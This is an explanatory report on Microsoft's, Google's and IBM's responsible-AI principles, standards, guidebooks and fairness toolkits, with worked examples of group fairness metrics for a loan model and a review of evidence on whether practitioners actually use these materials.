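# Responsible-AI guidelines and toolkits from Microsoft, Google and IBM, and whether practitioners use them

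## What are responsible-AI guidelines and toolkits, and why do companies publish them?

Responsible AI refers to the practices by which organisations try to make AI systems fair, safe, private, transparent and accountable. Since 2018, Microsoft, Google and IBM have published a large body of material to support these practices: statements of values, rules for their own staff, written advice, forms to fill in, and free software. It is mostly intended for practitioners, the people whose job is to build or ship AI systems, including engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers. Many other organisations publish similar material. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) found 613 responsible-AI toolkits listed on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

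### Five kinds of material

The materials differ mainly in whom they address and in whether anyone has to follow them.

Principles are the broadest kind of guideline, addressed to employees, customers and the public. Google's 2018 AI principles set out seven objectives, one of which was to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google described the seven objectives as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but the text contained no test that a product team could pass or fail, and nobody outside Google could enforce it.

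An internal standard turns principles into requirements for a company's own teams. The main example is the Responsible AI Standard, whose second version Microsoft (2022) published. It required each team to complete an impact assessment early on and get reviewers' approval before development started. In the assessment template, teams list the demographic groups that each fairness goal concerns, or enter "N/A" where a goal does not apply. Teams then had to set a target for the largest acceptable difference between groups, test the system against it, and tell customers about any remaining gap. The standard applies only within Microsoft, and it prescribes a procedure more than a result, since each team chose its own target and the fairness requirements did not forbid releasing a system that missed it.

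Guidelines are written advice that is voluntary unless an employer writes it into its own rules. Google's *Responsible AI practices*, for example, gives developers a set of recommendations, starting with designing around the people who will use the system. Google also has a *People + AI Guidebook* for designers and product teams. Checklists put similar advice into items to work through.

A documentation format is a template for recording facts about a system. In *FactSheets* (2018), Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM proposed a format in which the supplier of an AI service would record the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins for customers to examine. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in telecommunications and transport, in which a supplier attests to the results of testing its own product. They wanted factsheets to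 be voluntary at first. The model card, which researchers at Google proposed, covers a single model rather than a whole service.

The last category is fairness toolkits, software libraries that measure differences in how a model treats groups and offer methods to reduce them. IBM has AI Fairness 360, Microsoft started Fairlearn, and Google has Fairness Indicators. IBM's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* is written for data scientists, data engineers and developers, and invites outsiders to add their own methods. Anyone can download these libraries, but using them is voluntary, even inside Microsoft. The company's 2022 Standard required teams to test for differences between groups but only recommended Fairlearn, "if appropriate for the system", so a team could comply fully without using it.

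Some researchers use the word "toolkit" more loosely. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) applies it to any curated collection of tools and materials, which can include case studies or instructions for a group activity as well as code, so different authors' counts of "toolkits" are hard to compare.

### Three kinds of unfairness

Fairlearn defines unfairness by its effects on people rather than by its causes or anyone's intent, because prejudice in past decisions, too little data about a group and flaws in a system's design are difficult to tell apart and often make one another worse. For the same reason, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a chapter of Fairlearn's user guide, avoids the word "bias", which IBM uses freely. Microsoft's 2022 Standard set a separate goal for each of three kinds of harm.

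A system can work worse for some people than for others. This is usually called a quality-of-service harm, and it can happen even when nobody is refused anything. In March 2020, an academic study reported that speech-to-text products from across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for members of some Black communities as for white users. In the post announcing its new Standard, Microsoft (2022) conceded that its testing before release had not properly accounted for the variety in how people speak.

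An allocation harm occurs when a system gives some groups fewer opportunities or resources. *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) illustrates this with software that screens résumés and selects men more often than women. A lending system can cause the same kind of harm by approving fewer loans for some groups. Microsoft applied its allocation goal to finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare.

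The remaining kind concerns how a system portrays people. For example, a search engine may complete a half-typed question about an ethnic group with a stereotype. Fairlearn's maintainers also describe erasure, such as a text generator returning nothing when asked about female scientists of the 1800s. Microsoft addressed stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs in a single goal.

Fairness toolkits do not cover all of this. Fairlearn's maintainers say the package suits allocation and quality-of-service harms best because those are the easiest to measure, and Microsoft's *Fairlearn whitepaper* (2020) stated that the software could reduce stereotyping only indirectly. This limit matters a good deal for models that generate text or pictures, though little for models that approve loans.

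To measure differences between groups, a team first has to sort people by some characteristic, called a sensitive attribute. Common examples are sex, race and age. In its fairness glossary, Google defines a sensitive attribute as one that may deserve special consideration for legal, ethical, social or personal reasons. This definition is broader than the list of classes protected by anti-discrimination law and can include, for example, whether someone is a native speaker of a language. Microsoft's Standard also had teams consider combinations of attributes, because a system that worked well on average for women and for older people could still fail older women.

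A model can still treat groups unequally after the sensitive attribute is deleted from its data. Suppose a lender's model has no data on applicants' ethnicity but tends to reject people from a certain postal code. If members of one ethnic group are more likely to live there, the model will reject them more often, because the postal code acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Fairlearn's maintainers point out that a model may sometimes do better with the attribute included. Fairlearn also requires data on which group each person belongs to, so a company that never collected this information cannot use it to compare groups.

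### From 2018 to 2026

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and began their search at 2018, the year when, by their account, most technology companies started to engage actively with the subject. The main dates for the three companies are these:

- **June 2018:** Google published its principles, which Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) later called a "charter".
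- **September 2018:** IBM released AI Fairness 360, which a team of its researchers had built as a summer project. Vanian (2018), in *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence*, reported the launch on 19 September.
- **Autumn 2019:** Microsoft introduced the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, for internal use only.
- **May 2020:** Microsoft described Fairlearn in a white paper.
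- **July 2020:** IBM moved AI Fairness 360 to LF AI, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, according to LF AI's *AI Fairness 360* page.
- **June 2022:** Microsoft published the second version of its Standard.
- **February 2025:** Google rewrote its principles.
- **September 2026:** Microsoft announced a rebuilt Standard alongside its third annual transparency report.

The rebuilt Standard has separate requirements for models, platform services and finished applications. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* adds that new chapters divide duties between those who develop a system and those who deploy it. The tools that Microsoft highlighted in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post that accompanied the report, do not include Fairlearn and are mostly for attacking, testing and controlling AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

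### Why the companies publish them

Google published its AI principles after an embarrassing protest by its own employees. They objected to the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon research project on using AI to help weapons systems identify targets, and Google left the project (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft likewise named the speech-to-text findings among the experiences that shaped its 2022 Standard. Deng and colleagues describe a similar pattern among individual teams. In the early studies, developers who tested for fairness at all typically did so after a public incident or because one person pushed for it.

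Another motive was to encourage customers to adopt AI. Arnold and colleagues argued that suppliers had no way to tell buyers how they had dealt with fairness or security, and called this "a major impediment to broad AI adoption". IBM announced AI Fairness 360 together with a survey of 5,000 executives about the hurdles to adopting AI, according to the company announcement that appears in TweakTown's *IBM Takes Major Step in Breaking Open the Black Box of AI* (2018). The trade site TOP500 concluded in *IBM Introduces Software to Alleviate AI Bias* that free software would make AI more usable and that customers would then spend money with IBM. The researchers who built the toolkit, however, wrote in *AI Fairness 360* (2018) that they wanted to help move fairness algorithms from research into industrial use.

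The third motive is law, and Microsoft's account of it has changed. In 2022 the company wrote that laws were "lagging behind" and that its Standard filled a "policy gap". *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) instead presents Microsoft's earlier investment as preparation for complying with new rules and for helping its customers comply. The company's *Principles and approach* page now links the Standard directly to compliance with emerging AI laws.

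Critics argue, often under the label "ethics washing", that voluntary guidelines and toolkits let companies improve their reputations with little effort and give them an argument against binding law. These two claims need to be assessed separately because the evidence for them is not equally good.

Google's conduct is the strongest evidence for critics who say companies publish guidelines for their reputation. In 2018 the company promised that its principles would govern its decisions, but in 2025 it dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. EPIC, a privacy watchdog in Washington, called this a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Google also cut the section on unfair bias in its *AI Principles*, which had named race, gender, income and other sensitive characteristics, to a single clause. Deng and colleagues found a less visible version of the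 problem in finance, human resources and healthcare, where organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal commitment but rarely supplied the expertise or support to carry it out. Wong and colleagues analysed 27 toolkits from companies and other bodies and found that most gave no guidance on workplace power, so they would be little help to an engineer whose manager is pressing to ship a product.

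It is harder to establish that voluntary materials hold off law. Arnold and colleagues warned that compulsory outside checks might "unnecessarily stifle" a young industry, and they hoped precise specifications would avoid the need for third-party testing. But they also argued that suppliers should not choose their own metrics, since a supplier could pick conditions that flatter its product, and they discussed how factsheets might become an industry requirement. These arguments don't show that any legislature held back because a company had published a voluntary document.

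The companies answer that the materials change what they sell. Microsoft's best example is its face-analysis service. While bringing it into line with the 2022 Standard, the company announced that it would retire features that inferred people's emotions, gender and age from their faces, and it restricted who could use its facial recognition. Withdrawing a feature means giving something up, so it is better evidence than a statement of values. But the explanation comes from Microsoft itself, which also cited experts' doubts about whether software can read emotions from faces at all. Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, gave a different defence in 2025, pointing to global competition for leadership in AI and a more complex geopolitical landscape. That may explain why Google changed its pledge, but it does little to rebut the charge that the pledge was easy to abandon.

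### What counts as using them

Much of this dispute is about whether practitioners use the materials, and "use" can mean at least four things. A data scientist may have heard of Fairlearn, may have tried it once on a practice dataset, may run it before every release, or may have retrained or withdrawn a model because of its results. Each is a stronger claim than the one before, and evidence that people have heard of a toolkit is very weak evidence that it ever changed a product.

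Researchers have mostly studied the weaker senses of "use". According to Deng and colleagues, researchers in early studies often introduced participants to a tool, and many participants had never heard of it. Such studies can show how people fare when they try a toolkit, but not whether they would have picked it up unprompted. In studies since 2023, many participants reported that they already used such tools at work. This is a real change, though most of the evidence for it is what people told interviewers. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews, only three on contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two on controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes some of these materials.

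Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness, which means recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to the organisation, from knowledge, which means having the skills and training needed to act on it. They found much more progress on awareness than on knowledge.

Outside observers have trouble verifying even routine use. Wong and colleagues wanted to include only toolkits that practitioners had adopted, but they could not verify adoption, so they used proxies such as search rankings, mentions in practitioners' lists, and signs of community activity around open-source code. As for whether the tools change actual systems, *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that researchers mainly evaluate usability. Only four of the publications it examined directly discussed whether a tool was effective, and one of those had tested a workshop guide in a classroom.

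## What do the written guidelines tell engineers to do about fairness?

Microsoft's instructions on fairness, in the 2022 version of its Responsible AI Standard, are far more detailed than Google's or IBM's. Google and IBM mainly give advice about data and suggest questions for teams to discuss. None of the three companies' main texts sets a numerical limit on differences between groups.

### Microsoft's 2022 Standard

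A system could fall under more than one of Microsoft's three fairness goals, and its team then had to work through the requirements of each.

The quality-of-service goal covered systems that might work worse for some demographic groups, but only where Microsoft could remedy the difference "by building the system differently". A team had to take these steps:

1. Identify the groups that might get worse service, given what the system was for and where Microsoft would release it, and put them in order of priority.
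2. Check how well each dataset covered those groups, and collect more data to close any gaps.
3. Choose the metrics and the test data, and decide whether to test any components separately as well as the whole system.
4. Set a target for the largest acceptable difference between groups on each metric. The team could also set a minimum level of performance for every group.
5. Test the system against those targets.
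6. Reconsider the design, including the training data, the input variables and the training algorithm, in order to raise any group that fell below the minimum and to shrink the differences between groups.
7. Write down any "justifiable factors" that accounted for the differences that remained.
8. Record the results, decide how often to repeat the test, and tell customers about groups that might fall below the minimum and differences that might exceed the target.

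Without the optional minimum, a team could meet its target for differences by making the service equally poor for everyone. Microsoft also wanted teams to reduce even the differences within the target, while paying particular attention to those above it.

The "justifiable factors" are harder to assess. Microsoft's examples were background noise for speech recognition and image resolution for facial recognition. The first probably comes from experience. Microsoft wrote that the Standard recorded the pattern it had followed to improve its speech-to-text technology, and that it had learned to bring in experts early to understand why performance varied. But a factor can explain a difference in performance without justifying it. If members of one group more often use a speech product in noisy workplaces, noise may account for the whole difference, but the product still works worse for them. The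 public text contains no rule for deciding when a factor justifies a difference.

For the allocation goal, teams followed nearly the same steps, but compared the rates at which a system gave resources or opportunities to each group. Suppose a model approves 60% of men's loan applications and 48% of women's. The absolute difference is 12 percentage points, and the relative difference is 20%, because 48 is 20% less than 60. Microsoft let teams use either measure, and the choice can decide whether a system passes. A stricter model that approves 5% of men and 4% of women has the same relative difference, but an absolute difference of one point. If the limit were an absolute difference of five points, the stricter model would pass and the other would fail.

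Equal approval rates do not guarantee equal accuracy. A lender could approve men and women at the same rate while making many more mistakes about women, approving some who cannot repay and rejecting others who can. A team following the quality-of-service goal could detect this if it chose a metric that counted errors.

Microsoft acknowledged that reducing differences might appear to affect a system's performance and that it was "seldom clear" how to make the trade-off. It gave teams no rule for this either, but required them to consult a company lawyer about their approach and how to document it.

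The goal on stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs was much looser. A team had to choose groups, plan and carry out an evaluation, reconsider the design, record the results and tell customers about the risks, but it did not have to choose a metric or set a target. Microsoft explained that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced than methods for the other two kinds. It recommended red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad outputs, along with a way for users to report problems and a plan for dealing with them.

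The fairness goals had stricter rules for targets missed after release than before it. If a released system stopped meeting its fairness targets, the team had to consult the reviewers and develop a plan to close the gap. Before release, the fairness goals didn't require a team that missed its targets to agree on a plan with its reviewers, as the goals for human oversight and for making systems understandable did. Reviewers would, however, see the impact assessment again before each new release stage.

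Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples before publishing the Standard, so its own teams may have had more guidance than the public version contains, possibly including typical targets.

### The rebuilt Standard of 2026

In the rebuilt Standard, the Developer Chapter applies to AI technologies that Microsoft makes itself. The Deployer Chapter, which had no equivalent in earlier versions, applies when Microsoft offers its own employees or outside users an AI application made by another company. According to Microsoft, teams deploying such an application must study the original developer's documentation, evaluate the risks of their particular use, monitor the application after launch and tell users about its limits.

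The Developer Chapter sets core requirements that always apply to each of three kinds of technology: models, the platform services on which customers build AI systems, and finished applications. The first requirement is to "know" the technology by working out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra checks. Scenario requirements add duties in particular cases, such as highly capable "frontier" models, agents that act on a user's behalf, and systems that hold open-ended personal conversations. For these conversations, teams must use techniques to prevent human-like behaviour and add stronger safeguards for young people. This structure is meant to let Microsoft add or change scenarios as the technology develops, without rewriting the whole Standard.

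Microsoft does not appear to have published the full text of the Standard, and very little about its fairness rules is public. Neither the September 2026 announcement nor Microsoft's summary page contains any of the rules, although the company still lists fairness among its six AI principles. The transparency report's chapters on the Standard offer only hints. Microsoft has added tests of "fair representation of people" to an internal benchmarking platform, and it says that Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, will refuse to profile people by protected characteristics. Systems that could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities still go through a special review, which would probably apply to a loan model.

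Microsoft's 2022 Standard is the latest version whose fairness rules the public can read in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether a team must still choose groups, set a maximum difference between them and disclose any difference that remains. These requirements may have survived under new headings, since Microsoft described the new Standard as building on its existing principles, but they may also have changed a good deal.

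### Microsoft's design guidelines and checklist

In the 2022 Standard, Microsoft also recommended the *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, 18 design recommendations that its researchers published in 2019. Two bear on fairness. One advises designers to match the social norms of the system's users, and the other to make sure the system's language and behaviour do not reinforce unfair stereotypes. Both concern what a user experiences, so they are more useful for a voice assistant than for a model that scores applications without the applicant seeing it. Microsoft recommended the guidelines under its goals for oversight, understandable systems and handling failures, but not under any of the three fairness goals.

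The AI Fairness Checklist covers much more of the development process. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes it as having six stages: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. A team would start using it while still envisioning the product, for example in a planning meeting or a "pre-mortem", where people imagine that a project has failed and ask why. The team would continue using it after launch.

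Four researchers, including Vaughan and Wallach of Microsoft Research, designed the checklist with 48 practitioners. The practitioners came from a dozen technology companies and were working on 37 products, services or consulting projects, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Research Leads Team to Author AI Ethics Checklist* (2020). The items are tasks such as "define fairness criteria" rather than yes-or-no questions, which makes the list harder to complete without thinking.

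In *AI Fairness Checklist*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) told teams to add, revise or remove items to suit their circumstances, and warned that completing the items "will not guarantee fairness". They reasoned that no single definition of fairness applies equally well to every use of AI, which is sensible because a speech recogniser and a hiring model can fail people in very different ways. However, a team can also remove an awkward item and still truthfully say that it used the checklist.

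### Google's principles and guidebook

Google's 2018 principle on bias was a short paragraph in which the company said it would seek to avoid unjust effects on people, particularly those related to race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief. Google also acknowledged that distinguishing fair from unfair bias is not always simple and differs between cultures and societies.

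In February 2025, Google replaced this paragraph with a single clause. In it, the company commits to designing and testing its systems carefully, monitoring them and building in protections, so as to limit harm and unexpected results and "avoid unfair bias". The company dropped the list of characteristics and the acknowledgement that people disagree about fairness. The new wording mentions testing and monitoring, which the 2018 paragraph on bias did not, but an engineer could not learn from either version what to test or what to do after a bad result.

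The People + AI Guidebook, by Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR), gives more practical advice. Its chapter on data, *Data Collection*, describes four ways a system can fail people. Three resemble Microsoft's categories: reinforcing stereotypes, denying opportunities, and failing more often for certain groups. The fourth is "harm by disadvantage", in which a system infers unfavourable associations between a demographic characteristic and people's behaviour or interests. PAIR states that fairness has no standard definition and that its own advice is not exhaustive.

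Most of that advice concerns training data, which should reflect the diversity and cultural context of the people who will use the product. Sometimes a group needs a larger share of the data than it has of the population. In PAIR's example, half of the training data for speech recognition software in the United States might need to come from non-native English speakers, who are a minority, for the software to work equally well for everyone. The figure illustrates how to build a dataset, but PAIR sets no limit on how much worse the finished product may work for any group.

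PAIR also advises teams to think about who labels the data. For example, a product for recognising Indian dishes might suffer if all the labellers were American. It recommends testing the product with a diverse set of early users before launch. The accompanying worksheet, Google PAIR's *Data Collection + Evaluation*, turns the chapter into exercises, most of which take about an hour. In one, team members write headlines about data disasters they want to avoid.

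Google's *AI and ML ethics and safety*, which is written for developers, recommends looking for groups that are underrepresented in the evaluation data or might get worse results, and checking models against benchmark datasets. It also advises leaving sensitive features such as gender and ethnicity out of datasets. A team that took this literally and deleted gender everywhere could no longer compare results for men and women. A team can follow both recommendations by withholding gender from the model but keeping it in a separate test set. Even then, proxies for sensitive features, such as postal codes, would remain a problem.

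### IBM's *Everyday Ethics*

IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a booklet for designers and developers, organised around five practices. The one on fairness is "Minimize bias and improve inclusivity". IBM says that nobody can fully eliminate bias, but that a responsible team should minimise it through continuing research and data that represent a diverse population.

IBM recommends that when bias in the data becomes apparent, the team investigate where it came from and how to mitigate it. The team should also avoid intentional biases, schedule reviews to catch unintentional ones, and give users a way to point out biases it has missed. IBM adds that teams should include people of different ages, ethnicities, genders, academic backgrounds and cultural perspectives. It also provides discussion questions, such as how to update data collection as society changes.

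Much of the fairness section is about how the people who build the system think. IBM defines fifteen biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, and sunk cost bias, the tendency to justify past choices that no longer seem valid. These definitions could help, because a team that has spent a year on a model may be reluctant to scrap it even if it tests poorly. But an engineer can know all fifteen biases without knowing whether the model rejects too many women.

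The booklet's running example is a virtual assistant for hotel rooms. The team inherits guest data from the hotel, builds a version of the assistant, and realises that the data have introduced some bias. It starts again and retrains the model on "a bigger, more diverse set of data". IBM does not explain how the team detected the bias or would know that the second model was better. It does list AI Fairness 360, which can measure bias, near the front of the booklet.

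IBM does not appear to have replaced the booklet. Its *AI design ethics overview*, still online in July 2026, contains general statements about ethics and a promise to add material over time, but no steps for dealing with unfairness. *What is AI ethics?* (Clark and Kosinski, 2021), an explainer that IBM updated in April 2026, introduces the field more broadly and lists fairness among a dozen issues.

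### A loan-screening model under each company's text

A hypothetical team is building a model that recommends whether a bank should approve personal loan applications. Before release, the model recommends approving 60% of men and 48% of women, as in the earlier example.

At Microsoft in 2022, the team would have started work well before it had these figures. Microsoft had teams list, in an impact assessment, the people a system would affect and the possible benefits and harms for each, so the team would have listed applicants as well as the bank's staff. It would have chosen groups to compare, perhaps women, people over 60 and women over 60, and checked that its records included enough of each. Because Microsoft separately required systems to be fit for purpose, the team would also have had to document how well the model's output represented what the bank wanted to know. A missed payment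 within a year, for instance, is an imperfect sign that someone cannot afford a loan.

Suppose the team had set a limit of five percentage points on the difference in approval rates. A gap of 12 points would exceed it, so the team would have to reconsider the data, the input variables and the training method. If a revised model approved 57% of men and 50% of women, the gap would be seven points, still above the limit. The team could then document any factors it thought justified the difference, such as differences in existing debt, and tell the bank about the gap and the explanation. After that, none of the fairness requirements would stop the release, though the team's reviewers might.

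If the team worked from Google's guidebook, it would look first at the training data. It would ask whether the people in the bank's past records resembled future applicants, and it might collect more records from groups with few past borrowers. PAIR also tells teams to consider treating protected characteristics, and variables from which someone could infer them, differently from other data, which would lead a careful team to look at postal codes. Google also raises the problem of the missed payment in its *Responsible AI practices*, where it advises developers to consider when a gap between the label they have and what they want to predict would cause trouble.

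Some of the guidebook's advice would not fit the loan model very well. Who labels the data matters less when the labels come from repayment records. Early user testing would probably involve the bank's loan officers, who are the model's direct users, and could leave out the applicants. The team might well discover the difference between men and women, but the guidebook would not require the team to reduce it to any particular size or report it to the bank.

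A team following IBM's booklet would hold a review, discuss its own assumptions and set up a way for applicants to complain. If somebody noticed the gap, the team would look for its source and might retrain the model on more varied data, as in the hotel example. This could fail for loans, because if loan officers had treated women unfairly in the past, a larger collection of their decisions would contain more of the same unfairness. IBM's instruction to find the source of a bias is the right safeguard here, but the booklet doesn't explain how.

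### Specificity, groups and thresholds

The differences between the texts are easiest to compare side by side.

| Text | What a team has to do | Who chooses the groups | Limit on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022 Standard | Set targets, test, revise, document and tell customers | The team, with reviewers' approval of the impact assessment | The team sets it; none needed for stereotyping |
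| Madaio and colleagues, checklist | Work through six stages and define fairness criteria | The team | None given |
| Google, 2018 principles | Nothing specific | Google lists characteristics as examples | None |
| Google, 2025 principles | Design, test and monitor, with no stated method | Google lists none | None |
| Google PAIR, guidebook | Collect suitable data and test with diverse users | The team, based on its expected users | None |
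| IBM, booklet | Hold reviews, investigate bias and gather feedback | The team | None |

Only Microsoft's 2022 text lets a manager check, item by item, whether a team has done the work. This is partly because Microsoft wrote it as an internal standard, while the guidebook, checklist and booklet are voluntary. A fairer comparison would include Google's and IBM's internal rules. Still, the guidebook and the booklet could have helped engineers by including an optional sample fairness test.

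The result of a fairness test can depend on which groups a team chooses to compare. A model that treats men and women alike may still reject far more immigrants, and a team that never considered immigrants would not find out. Microsoft came closest to addressing this. It recommended that teams work with members of the groups concerned, experts in the field and user researchers, and it suggested a "community jury" for discussions with the people at risk. But these steps were optional, and a team could meet the requirement by choosing the groups itself and getting its impact assessment approved, without speaking to anyone in those groups. Microsoft's more specific advice on identifying people by age, gender identity and ancestry covered only North America.

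There are good reasons not to set one numerical fairness limit for every system. A five-point difference between groups in how often a music app makes a good suggestion is a nuisance, but the same difference in detecting a disease could lead to deaths. IBM similarly argues that the right criteria and metrics depend on the industry and the use. A universal limit could also encourage teams to stop reducing differences as soon as they met it.

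These reasons do not settle who should choose the limit for a particular system. A team that wants to release a product has an incentive to set itself a lenient limit. The IBM researchers had the same worry about suppliers choosing their own metrics. The 2022 Standard offered some protection because it put target-setting before testing, which makes it harder to adjust the target to fit the result. For allocation, Microsoft also required teams to tell customers about any remaining difference, even one within the target.

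For quality of service, Microsoft required teams to tell customers about differences that might exceed the target, but did not expressly require them to publish the target. A speech-recognition team whose target allowed a difference of 20 points might therefore have nothing to report about a difference of 15, while a team that allowed only two points would have to disclose a difference of three.

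## How do the fairness toolkits measure and reduce unfairness?

Once a team has chosen its groups and its target, it has to calculate the differences between groups and reduce any that are too large. IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which Microsoft started, can do both. Google divides these tasks among the What-If Tool, Fairness Indicators and TensorFlow Model Remediation. All five mainly suit models that sort people or items into categories, such as approved and rejected, and models that write text need other tools.

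### What goes in and what comes out

AI Fairness 360 works on a table of records. The user marks which column holds the outcome, which holds the sensitive attribute, which outcome is favourable, and which group is "privileged", meaning historically advantaged. IBM's researchers described the first release in *AI Fairness 360*. It could calculate 71 metrics and apply nine mitigation methods, which are algorithms that change the data, the training or the outputs to reduce a measured difference. Each method takes in a dataset and returns a changed one, so a data scientist can use the same code to measure before and after applying it.

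Fairlearn needs three columns of data to measure a model: the true outcomes, the model's predictions and each person's group. Its main component, MetricFrame, applies the user's chosen metric to each group separately and reports the differences and ratios. Fairlearn's standard fairness metrics compare the highest value across groups with the lowest, so the user does not have to name a privileged group, which is convenient when there are five ethnic groups instead of two. According to Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, the project has had independent governance since 2021, though three of the paper's six authors worked at Microsoft and a fourth had moved from there to Google. Volunteers and staff still maintain it, and piwheels' *fairlearn* page lists a new version from June 2026.

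The two toolkits overlap a good deal. According to its demonstration notebook, IBM's AI Fairness 360 offers Fairlearn's best-known mitigation method by calling Fairlearn's own code. Fairlearn has also added a method for learning "fair representations" of data that AI Fairness 360 had in 2018. A team's choice of method therefore matters more than its choice between these two toolkits.

Google's What-If Tool is the most visual of the five. A user loads a trained model and some sample data, picks one rejected applicant, changes her income or sex, and sees the model's new score. The tool can also find the most similar applicant whom the model approved, by adding up the differences between two people across every feature. It divides each numerical difference by the feature's standard deviation so that income in dollars does not outweigh age in years. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in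 *The What-If Tool*, estimated that an ordinary laptop could handle about 100,000 rows of tabular data, or 2,000 small images.

Editing one person's record is an easy way to find a crude problem, but an unchanged score is weak evidence that the model is fair. If a woman's score stays the same when the user changes her sex to male, the model may still be lowering her score because of a career break or a part-time job, which the edit didn't change.

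Fairness Indicators compares groups on a larger scale. The user defines "slices" of the data, such as women or women over 60, and the tool calculates error rates for each slice and compares them with a baseline. The *Fairness Indicators* page in the documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, shows how to repeat the comparison at several approval thresholds and add confidence intervals. When it launched the tool, Google (2019) cautioned that high performance across all slices does not necessarily prove that a system is fair.

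TensorFlow Model Remediation has two techniques that change how a model learns. MinDiff is meant to make a model predict the preferred outcome equally well for every group. Counterfactual Logit Pairing trains a model on pairs of examples that differ only in a reference to a sensitive attribute, and penalises it for scoring them differently. Radharapu (2023), in *Counterfactual Logit Pairing*, illustrated the need for this technique with Perspective API, a toxic-comment detector whose scores were correlated with mentions of identity. The technique can also change how well the model works for whole groups, so TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation* recommends using Fairness Indicators afterwards to check for gaps between groups.

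| Toolkit | What the user supplies | What comes out | Ways to reduce a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Records, outcomes, groups, and the favourable outcome and privileged group | Metrics with short explanations; changed data or predictions | Before, during or after training |
| Fairlearn | True outcomes, predictions and groups; training data for mitigation | Metrics for each group; changed data or a new model | Before, during or after training |
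| What-If Tool | A trained model and sample data | Charts, edited cases and metrics by group | Changing approval thresholds |
| Fairness Indicators | A model's results, slices and thresholds | Error rates by slice, with optional confidence intervals | None |
| TensorFlow Model Remediation | Training data and a model to retrain | A retrained model | During training |

### Measuring a loan model

Suppose a bank's model has decided 100 loan applications, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Half the applicants in each group are qualified, meaning they would repay.

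| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified | 30 | 20 |
| Qualified and approved | 27 | 10 |
| Unqualified and approved | 9 | 2 |
| Selection rate (approved ÷ applicants) | 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6 | 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3 |
| True-positive rate (qualified and approved ÷ qualified) | 27 ÷ 30 = 0.9 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 |
| False-positive rate (unqualified and approved ÷ unqualified) | 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3 | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 |

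The simplest fairness metrics compare selection rates and take no account of who was qualified:

- Selection-rate difference = selection rate of B − selection rate of A = 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3
- Selection-rate ratio = selection rate of B ÷ selection rate of A = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

When the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1, the model satisfies demographic parity. IBM's toolkit calls the difference "statistical parity difference" and the ratio "disparate impact", a term from American discrimination law. Fairlearn's maintainers avoid legal terms and name both measures after demographic parity. They also drop the minus sign, so Fairlearn would report the difference as 0.3. Teams often have to choose between the difference and the ratio, and the choice can decide whether a model passes, as the earlier comparison of strict and lenient lenders showed. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing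 the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, concluded that ratios are preferable unless the application gives a specific reason to use differences.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that do depend on who was qualified:

- Equal opportunity: P(approved | qualified, A) = P(approved | qualified, B)
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity, and also P(approved | unqualified, A) = P(approved | unqualified, B)

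Here P(approved | qualified, A) is the probability that the model approves a qualified member of group A, which is that group's true-positive rate. The bank's model fails equal opportunity by 0.4, since it approves 90% of qualified people in group A and only 50% in group B. It also fails equalized odds, because the false-positive rates differ by 0.2, with unqualified people in group A more likely to get a loan than those in group B.

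The toolkits condense equalized odds into a single number in different ways. Fairlearn returns the larger of the two gaps, 0.4. AI Fairness 360 has an "average odds difference", which averages the two gaps with their signs, giving (−0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = −0.3. This average can hide a serious problem, because gaps with opposite signs cancel out. Suppose a second model approves 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in group A, but 70% and 30% in group B. It is worse at judging group B, yet the gaps of −0.2 and +0.2 average to zero. Fairlearn would report 0.2. IBM's researchers wrote that zero means both groups benefit equally, which is wrong here, although their toolkit can also report the two gaps separately.

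Even a metric's name can mislead. Wexler and colleagues summarised equal opportunity as similar percentages of correct predictions among the people whom the model labels positive. Taken literally, their summary compares the share of approved applicants who were qualified, which is 27 of 36 in group A (75%) and 10 of 12 in group B (83%), so group B seems to do better. The wording is probably just loose, since they cite Hardt, Price and Srebro for the definition, but an engineer who took it literally would draw the opposite conclusion about the bank.

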